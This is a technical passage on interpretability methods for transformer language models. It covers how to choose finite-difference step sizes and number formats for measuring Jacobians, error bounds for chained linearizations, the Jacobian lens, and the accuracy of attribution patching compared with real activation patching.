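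Trained models often seem to violate the condition or come very close to violating it. Fernando and Guitchounts measured condition numbers of around a million in Llama's early blocks, so at least one of the two sublayers in such a block must have $\rho$ above 0.998. Jaca and colleagues measured values above one, but these leave out the effect of normalisation, so they don't show whether the condition holds. The bound on the final error doesn't depend on the condition.

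Baek tested the theory on GPT-2 in 18 runs with BF16 or FP16 arithmetic, using FP32 as the reference. The exact coefficients take too much computation, so the predictor uses substitutes. Its correlation with the measured error across stretches of text averaged 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a version without the product over later blocks. Including the product raised the correlation in 17 of 18 runs, so growth through later blocks helps predict the final error. Even so, a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance.

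In a second test, Baek replaced one low-precision block at a time with its FP32 version. In 26 per cent of cases, the predictor identified the block whose replacement helped most, compared with 8 per cent for picking one of the 12 blocks at random.

### Choosing a step size and a number format

A finite-difference measurement needs a perturbation large enough to exceed the rounding noise and small enough that the model responds linearly. Jaca and colleagues reached the lower limit in FP16. As they reduced the initial perturbation, the difference between the runs levelled off at about $4.9\times10^{-4}$. This is the spacing of FP16 numbers between 0.5 and 1, the range of most activations in their model.

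If this is the length of the whole difference vector, few coordinates can have differed, because independent rounding errors in all 1,536 would make the vector about 16 times as long. The initial perturbations in their main experiments had lengths of 0.00025 to 0.0005, no longer than the floor, so they were probably usable only because the first layers amplified them.

Suppose the output has rounding noise $s$ and the response has curvature $c$. With a step of size $h$, the error in the measured growth is roughly

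$$\frac{s}{h}+\frac{c\,h}{2},$$

which is smallest at $h=\sqrt{2s/c}$. If the stream's length, the growth and the curvature are all of order one, a reasonable first guess is $h\approx\sqrt u$. A central difference, which compares $x+h v$ with $x-h v$, cancels the leading effect of curvature and allows a larger step of about $u^{1/3}$. The table gives both steps as fractions of the stream's length.

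| Format | Unit roundoff $u$ | One-sided step | Central step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0039 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| FP16 | 0.00049 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| FP32 | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| FP64 | $1.1\times10^{-16}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |

A step of 6 to 16 per cent is hardly infinitesimal, so BF16 is a poor choice for estimating a Jacobian. Perturbations of this size may also run into activation plateaus, which have a different cause from the constant regime. In practice:

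- Use FP32 or FP64 throughout, and switch off GPU modes that round the inputs of matrix multiplications to fewer bits. Zhu and colleagues found that FP32 makes text generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower, but measuring growth takes only a few forward passes.
- Vary the step over several powers of ten. If the measured growth rises in proportion to $1/h$ as the step shrinks, it consists of rounding noise. The derivative can be read off where the growth stays constant.
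- Divide by the perturbation that the computer actually stored, which is the rounded value of $x+\delta$ minus $x$.
- Keep the hardware, batch size and software settings the same in both runs. Don't estimate the noise by repeating an identical run, because Du and colleagues obtained exactly the same bits each time with deterministic settings. Compare with a more precise format instead.
- If the result is still noisy, average over slightly shifted starting points or use a Jacobian-vector product. The latter never subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the perturbation can have length one.

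## How far a chain of linearizations can be trusted

Steps this small are used to measure a derivative. Interpretability researchers usually make much larger changes, such as replacing an activation with one from another text or adding a vector, and want to predict how the model will respond. A product of Jacobians predicts this only approximately, because each block responds slightly nonlinearly to a finite perturbation. This adds an error at each block, which later blocks pass on.

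### The error recursion

Let $\delta_\ell$ be the true perturbation at layer $\ell$, the difference between two actual runs. The linear prediction $\hat\delta_\ell$ starts from the same $\delta_0$ and follows $\hat\delta_{\ell+1}=J_\ell\hat\delta_\ell$. By Taylor's theorem, the true perturbation obeys

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = J_\ell\,\delta_\ell + q_\ell, \qquad \|q_\ell\| \le \frac M2\,\|\delta_\ell\|^2,$$

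where the curvature $M$ bounds the block's second derivative between the two runs. The error $e_\ell=\delta_\ell-\hat\delta_\ell$ therefore follows $e_{\ell+1}=J_\ell e_\ell+q_\ell$. If no block stretches any vector by more than a factor of $g$, then

$$\|e_{\ell+1}\| \le g\,\|e_\ell\| + \frac M2\,\|\delta_\ell\|^2 .$$

Rounding errors obey a recursion of the same form, but here the fresh error depends on how large the perturbation has become. Suppose the perturbation starts with length $r$ and itself grows at the rate $g$, so that $\|\delta_\ell\|=r\,g^\ell$. Block $\ell$ then adds an error of at most $\tfrac M2r^2g^{2\ell}$, and the remaining blocks stretch it by at most $g^{L-1-\ell}$. Adding up these contributions and dividing by the length of the linear prediction, $r\,g^L$, gives

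$$\frac{\|e_L\|}{\|\hat\delta_L\|} \;\le\; \frac{Mr}{2g}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} g^\ell \;=\; \frac{Mr}{2g}\cdot\frac{g^L-1}{g-1},$$

which becomes $MrL/2$ for $g=1$. The usable radius is the largest $r$ for which this bound stays below some tolerance, here 10 per cent.

| | $g$ | Relative error over 32 layers, $Mr=0.01$ | Usable $Mr$, 32 layers | Usable $Mr$, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
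| Marginal | 1 | 0.16 | 0.0063 | 0.0031 |
| Chaotic | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.0011 | 0.00005 |

For a tolerance $\eta$, the usable radius in the ordered case approaches the constant $2g(1-g)\eta/M$ as the depth $L$ grows. In the marginal case it is $2\eta/(ML)$, so doubling the depth halves it. In the chaotic case it falls as $g^{-L}$, and going from 32 to 64 layers reduces it by a factor of 22.

Block $\ell$ contributes to the relative error in proportion to $g^\ell$. At $g=1.1$, the perturbation grows 21-fold over 32 blocks, and about half of the error comes from the last seven. For a deep chaotic stack, the bound is approximately $M\|\hat\delta_L\|/(2g(g-1))$, which depends on the predicted perturbation only through its final length. If that length is small enough, the prediction is accurate at every layer.

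The formula assumes that the true perturbation grows at the rate $g$, but the error is part of that perturbation and feeds back into the curvature term. If every block adds its largest possible error in the same direction, the relative errors are 0.06, 0.19 and 4.7 instead of 0.05, 0.16 and 0.91. The formula is therefore reliable when it gives small values, but a value near one, such as 0.91, means that the linear prediction may have failed and is not a literal estimate of the error.

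### Why the bound is usually too strict

The bound allows for every block stretching the error by its maximum factor. For the trained Pythia-160M, Farid's measurements of single blocks correspond to $g\approx14$, while the whole stack stretches a perturbation by at most 1.8 per layer. The usable $Mr$ is below $10^{-12}$ with $g=14$ but about 0.0003 with $g=1.8$. The gap is large because consecutive blocks rarely stretch the same directions, as Fernando and Guitchounts also found in larger models.

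The fresh errors also rarely point in the same direction. For $g=1$, 32 equal errors at right angles to each other add up to a relative error of 0.03, compared with 0.16 if they were all aligned. $M$ describes the direction in which a block curves most, and an ordinary perturbation has only a small component in that direction.

### When it is too lenient

The division by $r\,g^L$ assumes that the perturbation grows as fast as the error does. But the perturbation may shrink by a factor $a$ at every block, while curvature turns part of it into directions that grow. The relative error can then reach about

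$$\frac{Mr}{2g}\Big(\frac ga\Big)^{L}\,\frac{1-(a^2/g)^L}{1-a^2/g}.$$

For $a=0.9$, $g=1.1$, $Mr=0.01$ and 32 layers, this is about 11. The linear prediction falls to 3 per cent of the perturbation's initial length, while the error may be as large as 36 per cent of it. Errors can outgrow the linear prediction in trained models too, because their cumulative Jacobians have a low effective rank and stretch a few directions far more than the rest. A Jacobian's prediction that a change will have almost no effect is therefore less trustworthy than a prediction of a large effect.

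Checking each block separately doesn't show whether the chain can be trusted either, because the skip connection makes almost any block look linear. Suppose a sublayer's response is a tenth as long as the perturbation, and a linear map gets this response completely wrong. The skip connection still carries the perturbation through exactly, so the error is only 10 per cent of the block's output difference, and a linear fit would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99. If the linear maps for 32 blocks each make such an error and later blocks don't stretch the errors, the total error is 57 per cent of the perturbation's length when the errors are at right angles to one another, and more than three times its length when they all point the same way.

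### The stream's length as the unit

Whether a perturbation of length 1 is small depends on the length of the stream it perturbs. A pre-normalised sublayer computes $F(\mathrm{norm}(x))$, and normalisation gives the same result for $x$ and $sx$, so the sublayer's output is also the same. Differentiating this equality twice with respect to $x$ shows that the sublayer's second derivative at $sx$ is $1/s^2$ times the one at $x$. If the stream becomes 100 times as long and the sublayer's weights stay the same, $M$ falls by a factor of 10,000.

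With $\varepsilon_\ell=\|\delta_\ell\|/\|x_\ell\|$ and $E_\ell=\|e_\ell\|/\|x_\ell\|$, the recursion becomes

$$E_{\ell+1} \le \tilde g_\ell\,E_\ell + \frac{\tilde M_\ell}{2}\,\varepsilon_\ell^2, \qquad \tilde g_\ell = g\,\frac{\|x_\ell\|}{\|x_{\ell+1}\|}, \qquad \tilde M_\ell = \frac{m}{\|x_{\ell+1}\|},$$

where $m$ is the curvature that the block would have for a stream of length one. The relative exponent has replaced the absolute one, and $\tilde M_\ell$ is a pure number that falls as the stream outgrows the updates. With $\tilde M_\ell=1$, the $Mr=0.01$ in the table describes a perturbation of 1 per cent of the stream's length.

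The conclusion depends on how growth is measured. In the Llama 3.1 8B example, the largest growth over 32 blocks was 615-fold in absolute terms but only about sixfold relative to the stream. For $Mr=0.01$, the bound is about 0.4 using the relative growth, but 11 using the absolute growth and a constant $M$, which makes linearization look unusable.

Normalisation is only mildly curved. If a perturbation is at right angles to the residual stream vector and $\varepsilon$ times as long, the linear prediction of the normalised vector is off by $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}-1$ times the normalised vector's length. This error is 5 per cent of the predicted change for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 24 per cent for $\varepsilon=0.5$. Attention and the MLP add further curvature.

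### A test of proportionality

In one published test of linearity, Jaca and colleagues found an exponent of $0.993\pm0.007$ for the middle layers. Exact proportionality would give an exponent of 1. The perturbations in their main runs had lengths of at most 0.0005, small enough not to change the first generated token.

How much curvature such a result could hide depends on the curvature's direction. If the curved part of the response points along the linear part, a relative error of 2 per cent moves the exponent by about 0.02, which the test would probably detect. If it is at right angles to the linear part, it hardly changes the length of the response, so a relative error of 8 per cent moves the exponent by only 0.007, about one standard error. Comparing the whole difference vector with the Jacobian's prediction would detect both kinds of error.

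The result is also hard to extrapolate, because the relative error grows in proportion to the intervention's length $r$. An error of 1 per cent at a length of 0.0005 would become 200 per cent at a length of 0.1. Larger interventions may cross the edge of an activation plateau, where the response changes so abruptly that the curvature near the original activation no longer gives a useful $M$. Linear predictions can therefore be tested only at lengths between the rounding floor and that edge.

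### Four linear maps

So far the linear map has been the exact Jacobian. Interpretability methods use several others, and they make different promises.

| Linear map | What it gets exactly right | Relative error for a very small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Jacobian at one input | The response to an infinitesimal perturbation of that input | Goes to zero |
| Map with frozen attention weights, gates and normalisation | The output at that input | Generally stays above zero |
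| Jacobian averaged over texts and positions | The average response to an infinitesimal perturbation | Stays above zero in a single text, unless all the Jacobians agree |
| Gradient of one output score | The response of that score to an infinitesimal perturbation | Goes to zero |

Suppose a method uses a matrix $A_\ell$ in place of each $J_\ell$. The error then follows

$$e_{\ell+1} = A_\ell\,e_\ell + (J_\ell-A_\ell)\,\delta_\ell + q_\ell .$$

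If $\|(J_\ell-A_\ell)\delta_\ell\|\le\eta\|\delta_\ell\|$ and $A_\ell$ also stretches vectors by at most a factor of $g$, the middle term contributes up to $\eta L/g$ to the relative error. With $\eta=0.01$ and 32 layers, this bound is about 0.3 in all three regimes. It doesn't depend on $r$, so shrinking the perturbation doesn't reduce this part of the error.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

An exact Jacobian predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly, but multiplying it by the input usually doesn't reproduce the output. Normalisation is the extreme case. Lengthening $x$ leaves $\mathrm{norm}(x)$ unchanged, so multiplying the Jacobian by $x$ gives zero, even though $\mathrm{norm}(x)$ is nonzero.

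*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) obtains a different matrix by treating the attention weights, the MLP gates and the normalisation scale as constants during differentiation. The remaining computation is linear in the input, and multiplying the resulting matrix by that input reproduces the model's output embedding almost exactly. The output can therefore be split into contributions from the input tokens.

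The same matrix can give a badly wrong estimate of how a change to the input affects the output, as the function $f(x)=x^2$ shows. Freezing one factor at the current value $x_0$ gives the linear map $x\mapsto x_0x$, which is exact at $x_0$. If $x$ then increases by a small $\delta$, the frozen map gives a change of $x_0\delta$, which is about half the true change of roughly $2x_0\delta$, however small $\delta$ is.

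A gated MLP unit behaves similarly. Raising its gate input changes its output, but freezing the gate makes the predicted change zero. Frozen attention includes changes in the values but omits changes in the attention weights. Frozen normalisation passes on the radial part of a perturbation, which real normalisation removes.

The frozen map exactly predicts how a model responds to a perturbation of any size when researchers hold its attention weights, gates and normalisation scales at their unperturbed values. They can carry out this intervention, but it differs from changing the residual stream and letting the weights, gates and scales change in response. The singular values of the frozen map therefore don't give the Lyapunov exponents of the original model.

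### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to find which words an activation disposes a model to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses one matrix,

$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

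where $x_{\ell,t}$ is the stream of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the final layer. The average covers 1,000 texts.

The lens uses an average Jacobian because a Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with that text's particular use of it, and the lens is meant to capture only the general tendency. It therefore isn't meant to predict the effect of an intervention in any given text. It also multiplies the average Jacobian by a whole activation, which is far from an infinitesimal step. The paper's interventions don't depend on the linear prediction, however. One swaps an activation's coordinates along two lens directions and runs the real model from there, so the lens only determines what to change.

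In roughly the first third of the model, the lens produces noisy and mostly uninterpretable lists of words. This could be because the Jacobians vary more from text to text over a longer span of layers, or because the early layers haven't yet formed concepts that the lens could find. The results were qualitatively the same when Gurnee and colleagues froze the attention weights while computing the Jacobians.

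The theory by Ostrow and colleagues can be used to estimate how far the average response is from the response in a single text. A direction's context coherence, $\rho_c$, is the length of its average response across texts divided by the average length of its responses. If the responses have equal length in all texts, the root-mean-square difference between a text's response and the average response is $\sqrt{1-\rho_c^2}$ times that length. This is 44 per cent for $\rho_c=0.9$ and 87 per cent for $\rho_c=0.5$, so the average is a good guide to a single text only when the direction is very coherent.

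Ostrow and colleagues also give an example in which averaging erases the entire spectrum of exponents. The Jacobian for every text has the same rapidly decaying singular values, but they are assigned to a fixed set of directions in a random order for each text. A few directions therefore dominate each Jacobian, while the average stretches all of them equally. In four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, they compared 768 Jacobians per model with their mean. Each Jacobian described how a small change at the middle block affects the last block one token later. The mean's leading singular values visibly differed from those of the individual Jacobians.

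The lens also favours directions whose influence is steady across later positions. The theory treats depth as time and token position as space, so each direction has a growth rate over layers, another over tokens, and a rotation per token. To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which hidden variables rotate by zero, a quarter or half a turn at every token. The predicted lag coherences, which measure how steady each variable's influence is across later positions, were 1, 0.35 and 0.24 respectively. The lens ranked the variables in that order for all eight random seeds at the first layer and for seven of the eight at the second.

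The theory was less successful at predicting the size of a coherence. For a hidden variable whose meaning flipped at random between contexts, it predicted a context coherence of zero, but the transformers' was much higher. The theory therefore explains which directions the lens favors, at least in small models, but doesn't predict how well the lens would forecast the effect of an intervention in a large one.

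### Attribution patching against real interventions

Researchers use activation patching to find which attention heads or MLP units cause a particular answer. They replace one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, rerun the model, and measure the change in a score such as the difference between two logits. This takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, by multiplying the gradient of the score by each component's change in activation, $\delta$. The gradient is the cumulative Jacobian projected onto a single output direction, so the estimate has the same first-order accuracy, but $\delta$ is finite because it is the full difference between the two prompts' activations.

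Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the estimate as

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the patched activation. If $\delta$ is a change in the stream and the score depends linearly on the final stream, the chain rule expresses the quadratic term as a sum over the blocks:

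$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta = \tfrac12\sum_\ell w_{\ell+1}^{\top}\,F''_\ell[\hat\delta_\ell,\hat\delta_\ell].$$

Here $F''_\ell$ is the second derivative of block $\ell$, and $w_{\ell+1}$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the stream after that block. This is the leading part of the error that the recursion bounds, evaluated along the actual directions instead of the worst-case ones. A Hessian-vector product computes it without constructing $H$ and takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass.

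Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the mean error on the five attention heads, units or layers with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks included completing a sentence with the right one of two names after a name swap, and completing a fact after a random token had replaced one word.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With quadratic term | With quadratic term, in five steps |
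|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 20 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22 | 47 | 18 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69 | 66 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53 | 51 | 49 |

Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the uncorrected error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent. In the names task, the correction behaved much as the theory suggests. It removed a large part of the error where the perturbation was moderate, but increased the error in Pythia-410M, where the perturbation was too large for a single second-order step. Dividing the perturbation into five steps reduced the error again.

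The error in the factual task is harder to explain, because the quadratic term doesn't account for most of it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the gradients along the path from one activation to the other gives the exact effect if the steps are small enough. Yet the error barely fell with five second-order steps, and it was still 64 per cent in Pythia-410M with ten steps of Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along the path. Either the score changes abruptly within a small part of the path, as it would at the edge of a plateau, or the measured effect includes something other than the change along that path. Much finer steps would distinguish these two explanations.

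Zhang and Wang also tried to predict the error from the curvature of the patched unit's own activation function. This local curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the score ($r=0.04$), and a correction based on it produced errors above 750 per cent. They report that the score's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, but the two have different units, so the near-zero correlation is the stronger evidence. A nearly linear component can still have a very nonlinear effect on the output.

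The warning score compares the quadratic term with the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 ranked seventh by its true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The score clearly flagged this error. In Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

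### Systematic errors and differences between models

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two methods on connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, and they infer from this that attribution patching overestimates effects by a factor of two. But an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and a slope of 0.53 then implies that the estimated and true effects have almost the same spread, so the low slope mostly reflects scatter. They did find a real overestimate for the largest outlier, where the response flattened as the activation moved towards its replacement, so the initial gradient was too steep.

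The accuracy also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5, so a successful check on one model doesn't show that the estimates are accurate in another.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small didn't make attribution patching on the residual stream more accurate. It compared the original model, a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, and a version with ordinary fine-tuning. The curvature that causes the errors must therefore come largely from attention and the MLPs, unless fine-tuning increased it there.

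Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors often don't average out over many prompts. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error, and each component tended to have similar errors on different prompts. A simple explanation is that the quadratic term keeps its sign when $\delta$ is reversed. If the true effect is $\delta+0.1\delta^2$ and $\delta$ is equally often 1 and −1, the average effect is 0.1, while the linear estimates average to zero.

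Regular errors are easier to correct. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured some effects exactly, learned each component's average error from them, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. In two Qwen models, this reduced the error in the average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent. For a single prompt, they measured a small sample of components and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to measure exactly the components with the largest estimates.

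### Error and distance between layers

The size of the error depends on more than the number of remaining blocks, since the measurements don't show the largest errors when patching in the earliest layers. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, Zhang and Wang's warning score was highest in layers 11 to 15 for the heads with large effects on the names task. For some changes to the input, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports good agreement in the early layers and increasing underestimates in later ones.

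These results don't contradict the bound, because a later patch has fewer blocks ahead of it but may start with a larger $\varepsilon$. The replacement activation comes from another prompt, and the difference between the two prompts' activations varies in size from layer to layer. Different layers also contain different components, and some have much more curvature downstream than others.

Attribution graphs have the same problem over a longer chain. They trace influence between learned features at different layers, using a first-order estimate for each connection. Zhang and Wang point out that the encoder that computes such features has a threshold or a similar nonlinearity, which adds more curvature. They leave measuring its size to future work. Even if every estimate were accurate for a small change, a path through many connections could still be wrong for a large one.

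To isolate the effect of distance, one could scale $\delta$ to the same fraction of the stream's norm at every starting layer, keep its direction fixed, and compare the true difference with the Jacobian's prediction after each later block. The relative error should level off in an ordered stack, grow roughly in proportion to the number of blocks in a marginal one, and grow exponentially in a chaotic one. Repeating the test with $\delta$ half as large would separate the relative error due to curvature, which would halve, from that due to errors in the linear map itself, which would stay the same.
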